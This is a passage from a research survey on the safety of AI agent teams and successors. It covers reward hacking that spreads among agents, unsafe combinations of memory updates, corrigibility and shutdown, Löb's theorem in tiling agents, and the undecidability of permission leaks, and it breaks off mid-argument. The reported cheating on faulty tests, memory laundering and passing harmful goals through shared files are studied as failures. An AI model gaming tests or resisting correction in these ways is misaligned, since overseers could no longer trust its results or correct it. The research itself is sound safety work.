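The interventions are better evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received them. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents, and it brought the news teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6.

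In contract terms, each coder in the original team guaranteed one part of the program, but those guarantees together did not ensure that the whole program was safe. Patients could go untreated even if every agent kept its contract. The safety lead supplied the missing guarantee.

### When agents copy one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

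When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected according to whether it had passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout. A certificate that "this agent rarely cheats" would have been accurate for an agent working alone but of very little use in predicting how the same agent would behave in a team.

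Cheating could start within the team. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

Catching cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

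Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, but cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so copying may not explain the whole difference. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

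One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. On this task, its good conduct did not depend on how its teammates behaved, which is what an evaluator would want to certify. This may not be true of other tasks or other Claude models. Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

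Agents that are safe individually are sometimes safe together, but testing one agent alone can't show whether they will be. Evaluators can improve the test by placing the agent among colleagues who cheat, ignore problems or approve bad work. If it behaves well in all these settings, its safety certificate needs weaker assumptions about its team and so covers more teams.

### Shared memory

Agents that pool their memory are partly merged. Their weights and instructions stay separate, but each agent's state includes the shared memory, so a note written by one agent changes the state of all of them. A class that certifies one agent must therefore be closed under every write the others are allowed to make, meaning that no such write can take an agent out of the class. In a simple case, Vaid's shared record, one accepted entry changed how most readers behaved.

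Pooling two memories combines their entries instead of averaging them, so the class of safe memories must be closed under union rather than convex. This condition holds if safety depends on each entry separately. For example, if neither store contains a password, the pooled store doesn't either. The condition can fail if safety depends on combinations of entries, for the same reason it can fail for Spera's capabilities.

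Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured such combinations inside a single agent that kept updating its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts on file, and another adds a new account to memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. The team studied only pairs in which each update was safe alone and did not make the agent less useful. In simulated banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe together, as were 19 of 1,243 in the largest of the three benchmarks. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe, so testing all pairs is not enough either.

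Testing every combination of updates soon becomes impractical as they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of updates that could interact, and check a combination when the agent is about to act on it. This left at most 1.27% of eligible combinations unsafe and required checking between a fifth and a third of proposed actions.

Filtering entries one at a time has another weakness, because agents rewrite what they store. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where an agent summarises unsafe material and later reuses the summary. Switching off the official memory may not stop the transfer. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents with harmful goals in their instructions passed those goals on through shared files while their memory interface was off.

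How much bad behavior carries over depends on what one agent hands to the next. Vaid had agents solve a second problem, with an empty record, after some of them had seen an accepted cheat on the first. When the same agent continued in one conversation, 70% of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on short notes instead of the full history therefore removed most of the effect in this experiment. Short notes would not have helped in the study by Mao and colleagues described earlier, because the saved procedures contained the harmful step.

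## Safe successors: inherited properties and proofs of trust

An agent that builds its successor may choose the successor's goals, code and training data, as well as the notes it hands over. The successor may later make the same choices for a system it builds. A specification can cover the whole chain if it requires every system to pass the specification on to its successor.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the best-known requirement of this kind. They call an AI system *corrigible*, or correctable, if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, although rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button, which should meet five demands:

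1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. Any subsystems or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues analysed several ways of writing such an agent's goal and could not show that any of them met every demand.

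The fourth demand makes the definition recursive, because a correctable agent must obey the button and build only correctable agents. If an agent obeys and builds only exact copies of itself, it is correctable if and only if its copies are, so the definition is consistent with either answer. We could settle this from the bottom up by first counting agents that obey and build nothing, then those that obey and build only agents already counted, and so on. The self-copying agent would never qualify, because its lineage never ends. We could also work from the top down, using the deletion algorithm described earlier, which first excludes agents that disobey, then those that can build an excluded agent, and so on. This never excludes the self-copying agent, so it counts as correctable. The top-down reading suits lineages with no fixed end, because it excludes an agent only if some finite chain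 of successors leads to disobedience.

An agent might even have its own reasons to keep this property. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that makes goal-maximising agents correctable, and found that the agents then have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proofs cover "non-hostile universes", but in hostile ones other forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

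### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design that is meant to satisfy all five demands, including the one about successors. The agent scores what it does on five objectives, in order of priority:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
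| $U_2$: access to the switch | 0 if the chance of a successful shutdown stays the same, otherwise negative |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 |
| $U_4$: low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other goals stays as achievable as before, otherwise negative, down to −1 |
| $U_5$: usefulness | Between $-B$ and $B$, depending on the task |

The agent maximises $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, where the weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The gaps between them are so large that no gain in usefulness can make up for a lie or an unapproved action.

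In a game with a single round, the proof works by substitution. Take any agent that sometimes acts without approval, and replace each such action with a request for approval. The deference score rises by 2, which adds $2\alpha_1$. The other scores can fall by at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ in total. The substitution therefore gains at least

$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5.$$

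The designer chooses weights that make this margin positive, so an agent that maximises its score never acts without approval. Similar substitutions rule out lies and high-impact choices, with margins

$$\Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \qquad \Delta_3 = c\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5,$$

where $c$, which is at most 1, is the size of the smallest impact penalty that can occur.

Nayebi also proves that no agent that maximises a single discounted reward can meet all five demands in every environment. One reason is that some environments let the agent replace its reward with a large constant. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid this result. But the weighted sum is also a single number, so the gaps can help only if the agent cannot replace that sum.

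A correctable agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, carrying out a task is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The agent asks for approval, receives it and carries out the task, even though shutting down would be less harmful.

### Testing the bound for several rounds

The longer game has $T$ rounds, and the agent can launch new agents, which receive the same five objectives. A reward $t$ rounds in the future counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent's learned objectives and its planning may both contain errors, which Nayebi combines into one number $\varepsilon_\gamma$. The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or makes a high-impact choice. The limit is

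$$\varepsilon_\gamma \left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j - \varepsilon_0}\right)\left(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the most that one changed action can alter the agent's score in all later rounds:

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Every margin must exceed $\varepsilon_0$, since otherwise a violation now might pay for itself later.

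This condition is much stricter than it looks. Because $c$ is at most 1, $\Delta_3$ is at most $\alpha_4$. But $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are all larger than $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. Together these give

$$\alpha_4 \ge \Delta_3 > \varepsilon_0 > \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4,$$

which is possible only if $1 - \gamma > 8\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$.

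The condition on $\Delta_1$ lowers the limit further. Since $\alpha_4$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0$, so do $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_2$. For $\Delta_1$ to exceed $\varepsilon_0$ too, $2\alpha_1$ must be more than $\varepsilon_0 + 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4$, which is more than $4\varepsilon_0$. So $\alpha_1 > 2\varepsilon_0$, and adding the weights gives $B_{\max} > 5\varepsilon_0$. Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon_0$ gives $1 - \gamma > 10\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/11$.

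Nayebi's appendix gives a limit on the discount factor of up to $1/3$. It gets that figure by raising $\alpha_4$ while holding the higher weights fixed, but those weights must stay above $\alpha_4$, so eventually they must rise too. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards for larger discount factors, but doesn't prove the theorem for clipped rewards. Scaling every reward down would not help, because the margins would shrink in proportion. Clipping only the extreme values could erase the differences the margins measure.

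With a discount factor below $1/11$, a reward three rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward now. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that plans a long project.

A low discount factor also makes the last factor in the bound very large. At $\gamma = 0.1$, slightly above the permitted range, and $T = 10$, it is $1 + 10 + \dots + 10^9$, or about 1.1 billion. Within the permitted range it is always more than 2.59 billion. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% over ten rounds, the product of the other two factors would have to be below about four trillionths. The last factor is so large because a violation in the tenth round lowers the agent's total score by only $\gamma^9$ times the margin, so even a tiny planning error could permit it. This is a worst-case bound, and the design may be much safer than the theorem guarantees. If the agent makes no errors,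 the bound is zero.

The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. The first concerns humans' loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent commits no violation, the chance that this measure ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. With ten rounds ($T = 10$), this bound is at least 95% for every level on the scale. The second is a net benefit to humans. It holds only if the agent's worst expected usefulness is at least $B$, which is also the highest usefulness possible, and even then the permitted error is zero.

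### What verbatim inheritance assumes

For a lineage, the most important gap is that the bound counts only the original agent's moves, so a descendant's lie does not count as a failure under the theorem. Nayebi instead secures the descendants by defining a launch so that the new agent always receives the parent's five objectives, word for word.

This assumes that a parent can copy its objectives. In a trained system, the objectives would be learned estimates. Nayebi suggests, for instance, estimating truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy. A successor with a different architecture would need its own estimates, which would have their own errors, and it might also plan worse than its parent. Even if each of 1,000 descendants had the same small failure bound as the original, the bound for the whole group would be 1,000 times as large.

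An objective copied perfectly can also have the wrong effect in a successor. The objective about access to the switch has to refer to the successor's own switch, and the successor has to defer to the people who supervise it. If developers later discover that the impact measure overlooks some kind of damage, every descendant will have the same fault.

Verbatim inheritance also depends on nobody altering the objectives afterwards. Nayebi considers attackers who do, and proves that no algorithm can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave. In the 2026 version, Nayebi adds a penalty if the agent changes its own objectives or gets people to change them, and acknowledges that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

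### Judging a successor that is not a copy

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a short online post, uses a toy model to show why copying is too limited. A program $X$ receives one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, where "yes" stands for safe behaviour, or whether it accepts another program $Y$, whose source code it is given, as its successor. $X$ is a *winner* if it answers "yes" to chocolate and accepts only winners. This definition is recursive in the same way as the earlier one.

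A program that rejects every successor can be a winner, but it can never improve. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself can also be a winner, but it would reject a version with one harmless extra line. The obvious improvement is for $X$ to accept $Y$ whenever there is a proof that $Y$ is a winner. The post lets $X$ check for a proof by consulting an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

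This program rejects itself. To accept itself, it would need a PA proof that it is a winner, so PA would also have to prove that PA never proves a losing program to be a winner. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that a losing program is a winner. PA would therefore in effect have proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

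Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the general problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted agents that approve of building agents like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile across a floor. They also wanted the maker to approve its successor without predicting what the successor will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this requirement the *Vingean principle* in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and reasoning that meets it is called Vingean reflection. A successor that is better at chess than its maker will find moves the maker would not have found, so the maker has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses its moves.

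### Löb's theorem

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that reasons within a formal system $S$ and may act only after proving a sentence $A$, such as "this action is safe". To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $S$ proves $A$, but it cannot conclude $A$ from that. It still has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

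The obstacle is Löb's theorem. If $S$ is consistent and includes PA, it can prove "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" only for sentences $A$ that it can already prove. Write $\Box A$ for "$S$ proves $A$", and suppose that $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A standard technique for self-reference gives a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \to A$, or "if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$".
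2. If $S$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L \to A$. It can verify its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\Box L$ too, and therefore $A$. This argument is simple enough to carry out within $S$, so $S$ proves $\Box L \to \Box A$.
3. By assumption $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$, so it proves $\Box L \to A$.
4. But $\Box L \to A$ is equivalent to $L$. So $S$ proves $L$ and, by verifying that proof, $\Box L$.
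5. Steps 3 and 4 together give a proof of $A$.

If $S$ could prove $\Box A \to A$ for every sentence, it would therefore prove every sentence, including $0 = 1$.

Suppose the machine builds a successor that acts only after proving in $S$ that the action is safe. The machine can prove that the successor will have such a proof for everything it does, but it cannot conclude from this that everything the successor does will be safe. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to approve, because the stronger system proves everything that $S$ proves.

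Despite the theorem, a gate can check a particular proof about a particular successor, and people who accept PA can rely on a gate that uses PA. The inductive invariants in earlier sections are proofs of this kind and cover a fixed list of changes. The theorem becomes a problem when a system has to approve another general reasoner that will itself use proofs to decide what is safe, such as a replacement for the gate.

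### Chains of theories

Letting the machine act on "$S$ proves $A$" as if it were $A$ handles the assistant's report, but Weaver shows that it does not go far enough. For each number $n$, let $A(n)$ state that $n$ is not the code of a proof of $0 = 1$ in $S$. The machine can prove that $S$ proves every one of these statements. If $A(n)$ is true, $S$ can prove it by a routine calculation, and if $A(n)$ is false, $S$ is inconsistent and proves anything. But the machine cannot prove the general statement "for every $n$, $A(n)$", because that would establish the consistency of $S$. If its permission to act depends on a general statement like this one, the machine cannot act.

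Another approach gives the maker a stronger theory than its successor. Let $S_1$ be $S_0$ plus, for each sentence $A$, the axiom "if $S_0$ proves $A$, then $A$". Repeating this step gives $S_2$, $S_3$ and so on. A maker that reasons in $S_1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $S_0$. But that successor must then give the system it builds a still weaker theory. A lineage that starts at $S_{100}$ can descend at most 100 levels, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Adding levels numbered by infinite *ordinals* does not solve this, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

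Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents an infinite chain of theories, $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$. Each $T_n$ endorses the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ on the condition that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the usual axioms of set theory. The chain stays consistent because each theory can check this condition for any given number but cannot prove it for all numbers. The drawback is that $T_0$ proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which almost every mathematician believes to be false.

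The paper's *parametric* construction uses a single theory with an extra symbol $\kappa$, which stands for an unspecified whole number. If $\kappa$ is positive and the theory proves a statement about $\kappa$, the agent may conclude the same statement about $\kappa - 1$. So when a successor proves an action safe for $\kappa$ steps, its maker can conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. The theory is consistent with every value of $\kappa$, so people outside the system can treat the guarantee as lasting for as many steps as they like. But the agent can never rule out that $\kappa$ is 0 and the guarantee has already expired. It is also unclear what $\kappa$ is supposed to measure in the real world.

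### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate to the language. $\mathrm{As}(A)$ means that $A$ is *assertible*: someone could give a perfect rational justification for it. The main rules are:

- From $A$, one may infer $\mathrm{As}(A)$.
- If $A(n)$ is assertible for every $n$, then "for every $n$, $A(n)$" is assertible.
- Every axiom of the system is assertible.

The system has no axiom of the form "if $A$ is assertible, then $A$". Because the system can express the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", such an axiom would make it inconsistent. Weaver also leaves out a weaker rule that would let the system infer $A$ once it has proved $\mathrm{As}(A)$. His earlier systems included that rule without contradiction, but it would complicate the next result.

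Under these rules, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. A designer can therefore let the machine act on $\mathrm{As}(A)$ wherever it could act on $A$, which removes the earlier difficulty. If the machine proves that the system proves $A(n)$ for every $n$, it can conclude that each $A(n)$ is assertible, and then that $\forall n\,A(n)$ is assertible. It can also act if it has proved only "either $A$ is true or the system proves $A$", because $A$ is assertible in both cases.

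This would be reckless if the system could prove false sentences assertible. Weaver proves that it never does so for sentences of arithmetic, as long as the original axioms are true. This result can reassure the designers, but the machine itself can show only that its system's consistency is assertible, not that the system is consistent. The logic also has to drop the rule that every statement is either true or false, at least for statements about assertibility. Because the result covers sentences of arithmetic, someone would still have to translate "this action is safe" into arithmetic.

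### Comparing how soon two programs can fail

In the chocolate model, replacing the acceptance condition with a conditional does not avoid the problem. Let $X$ accept $Y$ if PA proves the sentence $C$: "if $X$ is a winner, then $Y$ is a winner". $X$ no longer has to establish that it is a winner itself, but it now accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate. To see why, suppose PA proves $C$. Then $X$ accepts $Y$. A winner accepts only winners, so if $X$ is a winner, $Y$ is too, which is what $C$ states. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA proves $C$, then $C$". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $C$, so $X$ accepts $Y$. The argument does not depend on the choice of $Y$.

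The post's better rule counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it answers "no" to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that answers "no", and so on. $X$ accepts $Y$ if PA proves that $Y$ cannot lose sooner than $X$, meaning that for every $n$, if $X$ cannot lose within $n$ steps, then neither can $Y$.

This program is a winner. It cannot lose in one step, because it always answers "yes" to chocolate. If PA proves only true statements, no successor that $X$ accepts can lose in one step either, so $X$ cannot lose in two steps. Then its successors cannot lose in two steps, so $X$ cannot lose in three, and so on for any number of steps. $X$ also accepts itself, because no program can lose sooner than itself, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. In terms of the deletion algorithm, a successor must survive at least as many rounds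 as its maker.

A variant accepts $Y$ if PA proves that $Y$ answers "yes" to chocolate and accepts only programs that $X$ would accept. At least one program passes the step-counting rule but fails this variant.

No real computer has an oracle for everything PA can prove. A practical version would have to search for proofs and reject successors when the search took too long. This would be safe but might block good designs. The argument also relies on people's confidence that PA proves only true statements, which $X$ cannot prove. Finally, the model does not include probability, so a successor with a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing chocolate counts as a loser.

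### Agents that use probabilities

Most practical decisions rest on probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this observation. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones.

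Common decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying can only lose money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$45 on average, so an ordinary agent that expects this game has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes this reason by recommending, in each situation, the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays without modifying itself.

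Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. They assume the agent's results depend only on its behaviour, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification is then worth the same as some plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already made every choice has no later decisions to trust.

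A more realistic version of UDT chooses a response only when a situation arises, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives \$10 for green twice, \$5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it chooses green the other time, red has the higher expected value. Such an agent would gladly modify itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that this kind of agent never strictly prefers self-modification if:

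- each self-modification changes the response to one other situation and cannot set off further modifications;
- a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then responding in the new way anyway;
- the agent's estimate of what its best joint choice will achieve is at least as high as the value of the best pair of actions it could name;
- the best response in one situation stays the same when the agent takes the other situation into account;
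- the agent knows that it will follow its decision rule.

The agent does not need to know which actions it will choose later, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, but only barely. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption about joint choices to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also consider the limits on self-modification severe. A single training run far exceeds those limits because it changes an AI system's responses to countless situations.

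*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, relaxes the assumption about joint choices. If the agent's estimate can be too low by up to $\varepsilon$, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. It also shows that, under further conditions, an agent that learns from repeated decisions can reduce its average error to zero. One version requires the agent's beliefs about its choices in different situations to be independent. Other versions require the agent to explore, or accept choices that may not be the best overall.

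An agent whose average error tends to zero can still make infinitely many serious mistakes. If it made one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, their share of all rounds would shrink towards zero. One of them could be a self-modification that it can never reverse. Demski and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

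These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change, but they do not establish that it is safe, because an agent with a harmful goal would keep that goal too. They also allow a self-modification that is exactly as good as the alternative, and do not apply to changes that other people make. Demski has since moved closer to what AI laboratories do. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, his new work models human scientific progress and AI progress as two *logical inductors* in order to study when one should trust the other. Logical inductors are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove them.

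### Whether the problem can wait

*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, explains why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone needs to solve this problem in advance. Suppose an AI shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it will have to estimate the value of having that successor, and it will not predictably get this wrong. If it needs more certainty, it can study the question at least as well as we could. Christiano concludes that researchers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to hand it to such an AI safely.

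Christiano also rejects the idea that trust requires an axiom. People trust their own judgement to the extent that it has worked, not because they have proved it sound. They treat it as evidence that new facts can outweigh, much as they treat a wise colleague's opinion. On this view, good reasoners do not need the form of trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

Christiano argues that a series of self-improvements may be short, which would weaken the usual objection that a long series needs extremely high confidence in each step. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it can redo the earlier work. Developers can also test small changes in batches and have older versions monitor the new one. Christiano thinks the main danger is a bug that changes what the system is trying to achieve and makes it hide the change. Such a specific bug should be much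 rarer than ordinary ones.

This is a persuasive argument against making a solution to Löb's theorem a precondition for safe AI. It is less persuasive about testing, because tests can miss a defect even if nothing is trying to hide it. For example, Nief and colleagues' student model showed its preference for wolves under one system prompt but not another. Agents that update their memories after every task also don't wait for a batch of changes to be tested.

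The argument also depends on the first AI already sharing our values. If its values differ subtly from ours, it may estimate its successor's effects perfectly and still build one we would reject. In that case, we should not delegate the problem of building a safe successor to it.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano gives a separate argument for why a small initial error might not matter. He suggests that a sufficiently correctable system will tend to become more correctable over time, because it wants to keep its overseers informed and in control. If it noticed that a planned successor would be harder to correct, it would tell them or fix the design. Developers would then not have to get every detail right and preserve it exactly, because the lineage would repair small faults by itself.

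Repair could keep defects from accumulating without limit. Suppose each generation adds one unit of new defects. Without repair, the total grows by one unit per generation. If each generation also removes half of the defects it inherits, a lineage that starts without defects always stays below two units.

But repair may work only while the defects are small. Suppose it stops working above three units. A lineage with two units of defects would halve them to one, but a bad update that added 2.5 units would then bring the total to 3.5, and defects would start to accumulate. Soares and colleagues give a reason to expect such a limit. An agent that cares enough about some other goal has an incentive to avoid correction. Nobody has measured whether a real AI system has such a limit, or where it lies.

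Repair also depends on the maker recognising a defect. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, filtering the training data failed to detect it. The hardest defects to repair are those in the maker's own idea of correction. A system that treats a user's approval as proof that the user understood the proposal would see nothing wrong with a successor that does the same, and might "repair" one that stopped to explain the risks.

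## What can and cannot be decided about future versions

If a maker can overlook defects in its successor, a developer might prefer an automatic checker that reads a system's code and the list of permitted changes, then determines whether any descendant will be unsafe. Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about reasoners like itself, but this checker is subject to a limit that applies to every algorithm. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm finishes and answers it correctly in every case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the *halting problem*, whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable, and many questions about descendants are at least as hard.

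### Can a permission ever leak?

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem for permissions. Their model records permissions in an *access matrix*, with a row for each *subject*, such as a process or an agent, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object, such as reading or owning it.

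A command changes the matrix by carrying out a fixed list of operations if certain rights are present. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, an agent that launches a helper might use a command that creates a new subject and makes the agent its owner.

A system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in an access matrix cell that lacked it. Evaluators first remove trusted subjects from the matrix, since otherwise any owner allowed to share a file would make the system count as unsafe.

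No algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could predict every leak would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

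The subjects in this proof don't have to be intelligent. Simple commands are enough, as long as they can keep creating subjects.

Some restrictions make the question decidable. If no command can create subjects or objects, there are only finitely many possible matrices. With 10 subjects, 50 objects and 3 rights, there are $2^{1500}$. Harrison and colleagues prove that this case is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A cap on the number of agents therefore makes the question decidable, but known algorithms can take exponential time to answer it.

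Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command then can't both create a subject and assign rights over it, so new subjects are interchangeable and a leak never needs more than a few of them. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) shows that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions, and repairs it. By the paper's bound, if the system with 10 subjects can leak a right at all, it can do so within 2,000 commands. But systems restricted this way are too limited for most purposes, because a process can't create a file and become its owner in one command.

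Safety remains undecidable even if a system can only add rights, subjects and objects, and never delete them, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Safety can be much easier to decide for particular designs. O'Reilly's security textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes a system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year, whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

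A proof about one system can be easy, as an example from Tripunitara and Li shows. Subjects in that system can create other subjects and files without limit, but only one command grants the right to read something, and whoever uses it must already have that right. If nobody has a right to read anything at the start, nobody ever will. This is an inductive invariant, and checking it means looking at six commands.

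### Rice's theorem and self-modification

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on a program's outputs, not on how its code is written. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever output the password. A computer can still check whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines by counting them, because that is a property of the code.

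The password property is undecidable because a perfect checker for it would solve the halting problem. For any machine $M$, we can write a program that runs $M$ and, if $M$ halts, outputs the password. This program is unsafe exactly when $M$ halts. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial property.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program $x$ into its next version $\Phi(x)$, where the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour. Suppose that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the change, and that the change makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program $x$, whether

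$$x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}.$$

Keeping the same status after the change is a property of a program's behaviour. The silent program has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so the property is non-trivial and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable.

He concludes that even when we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input. The change keeps the program's response to input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is therefore correct for every system we know to be safe. The undecidable question in the example is whether the *current* program is safe.

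The conclusion does hold for some other changes. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with 0 or 1, so 2 is a forbidden output. For any machine $M$, let $p_M$ be the program that takes a number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if $M$ has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Every $p_M$ is safe because it always finishes and outputs only 0 or 1.

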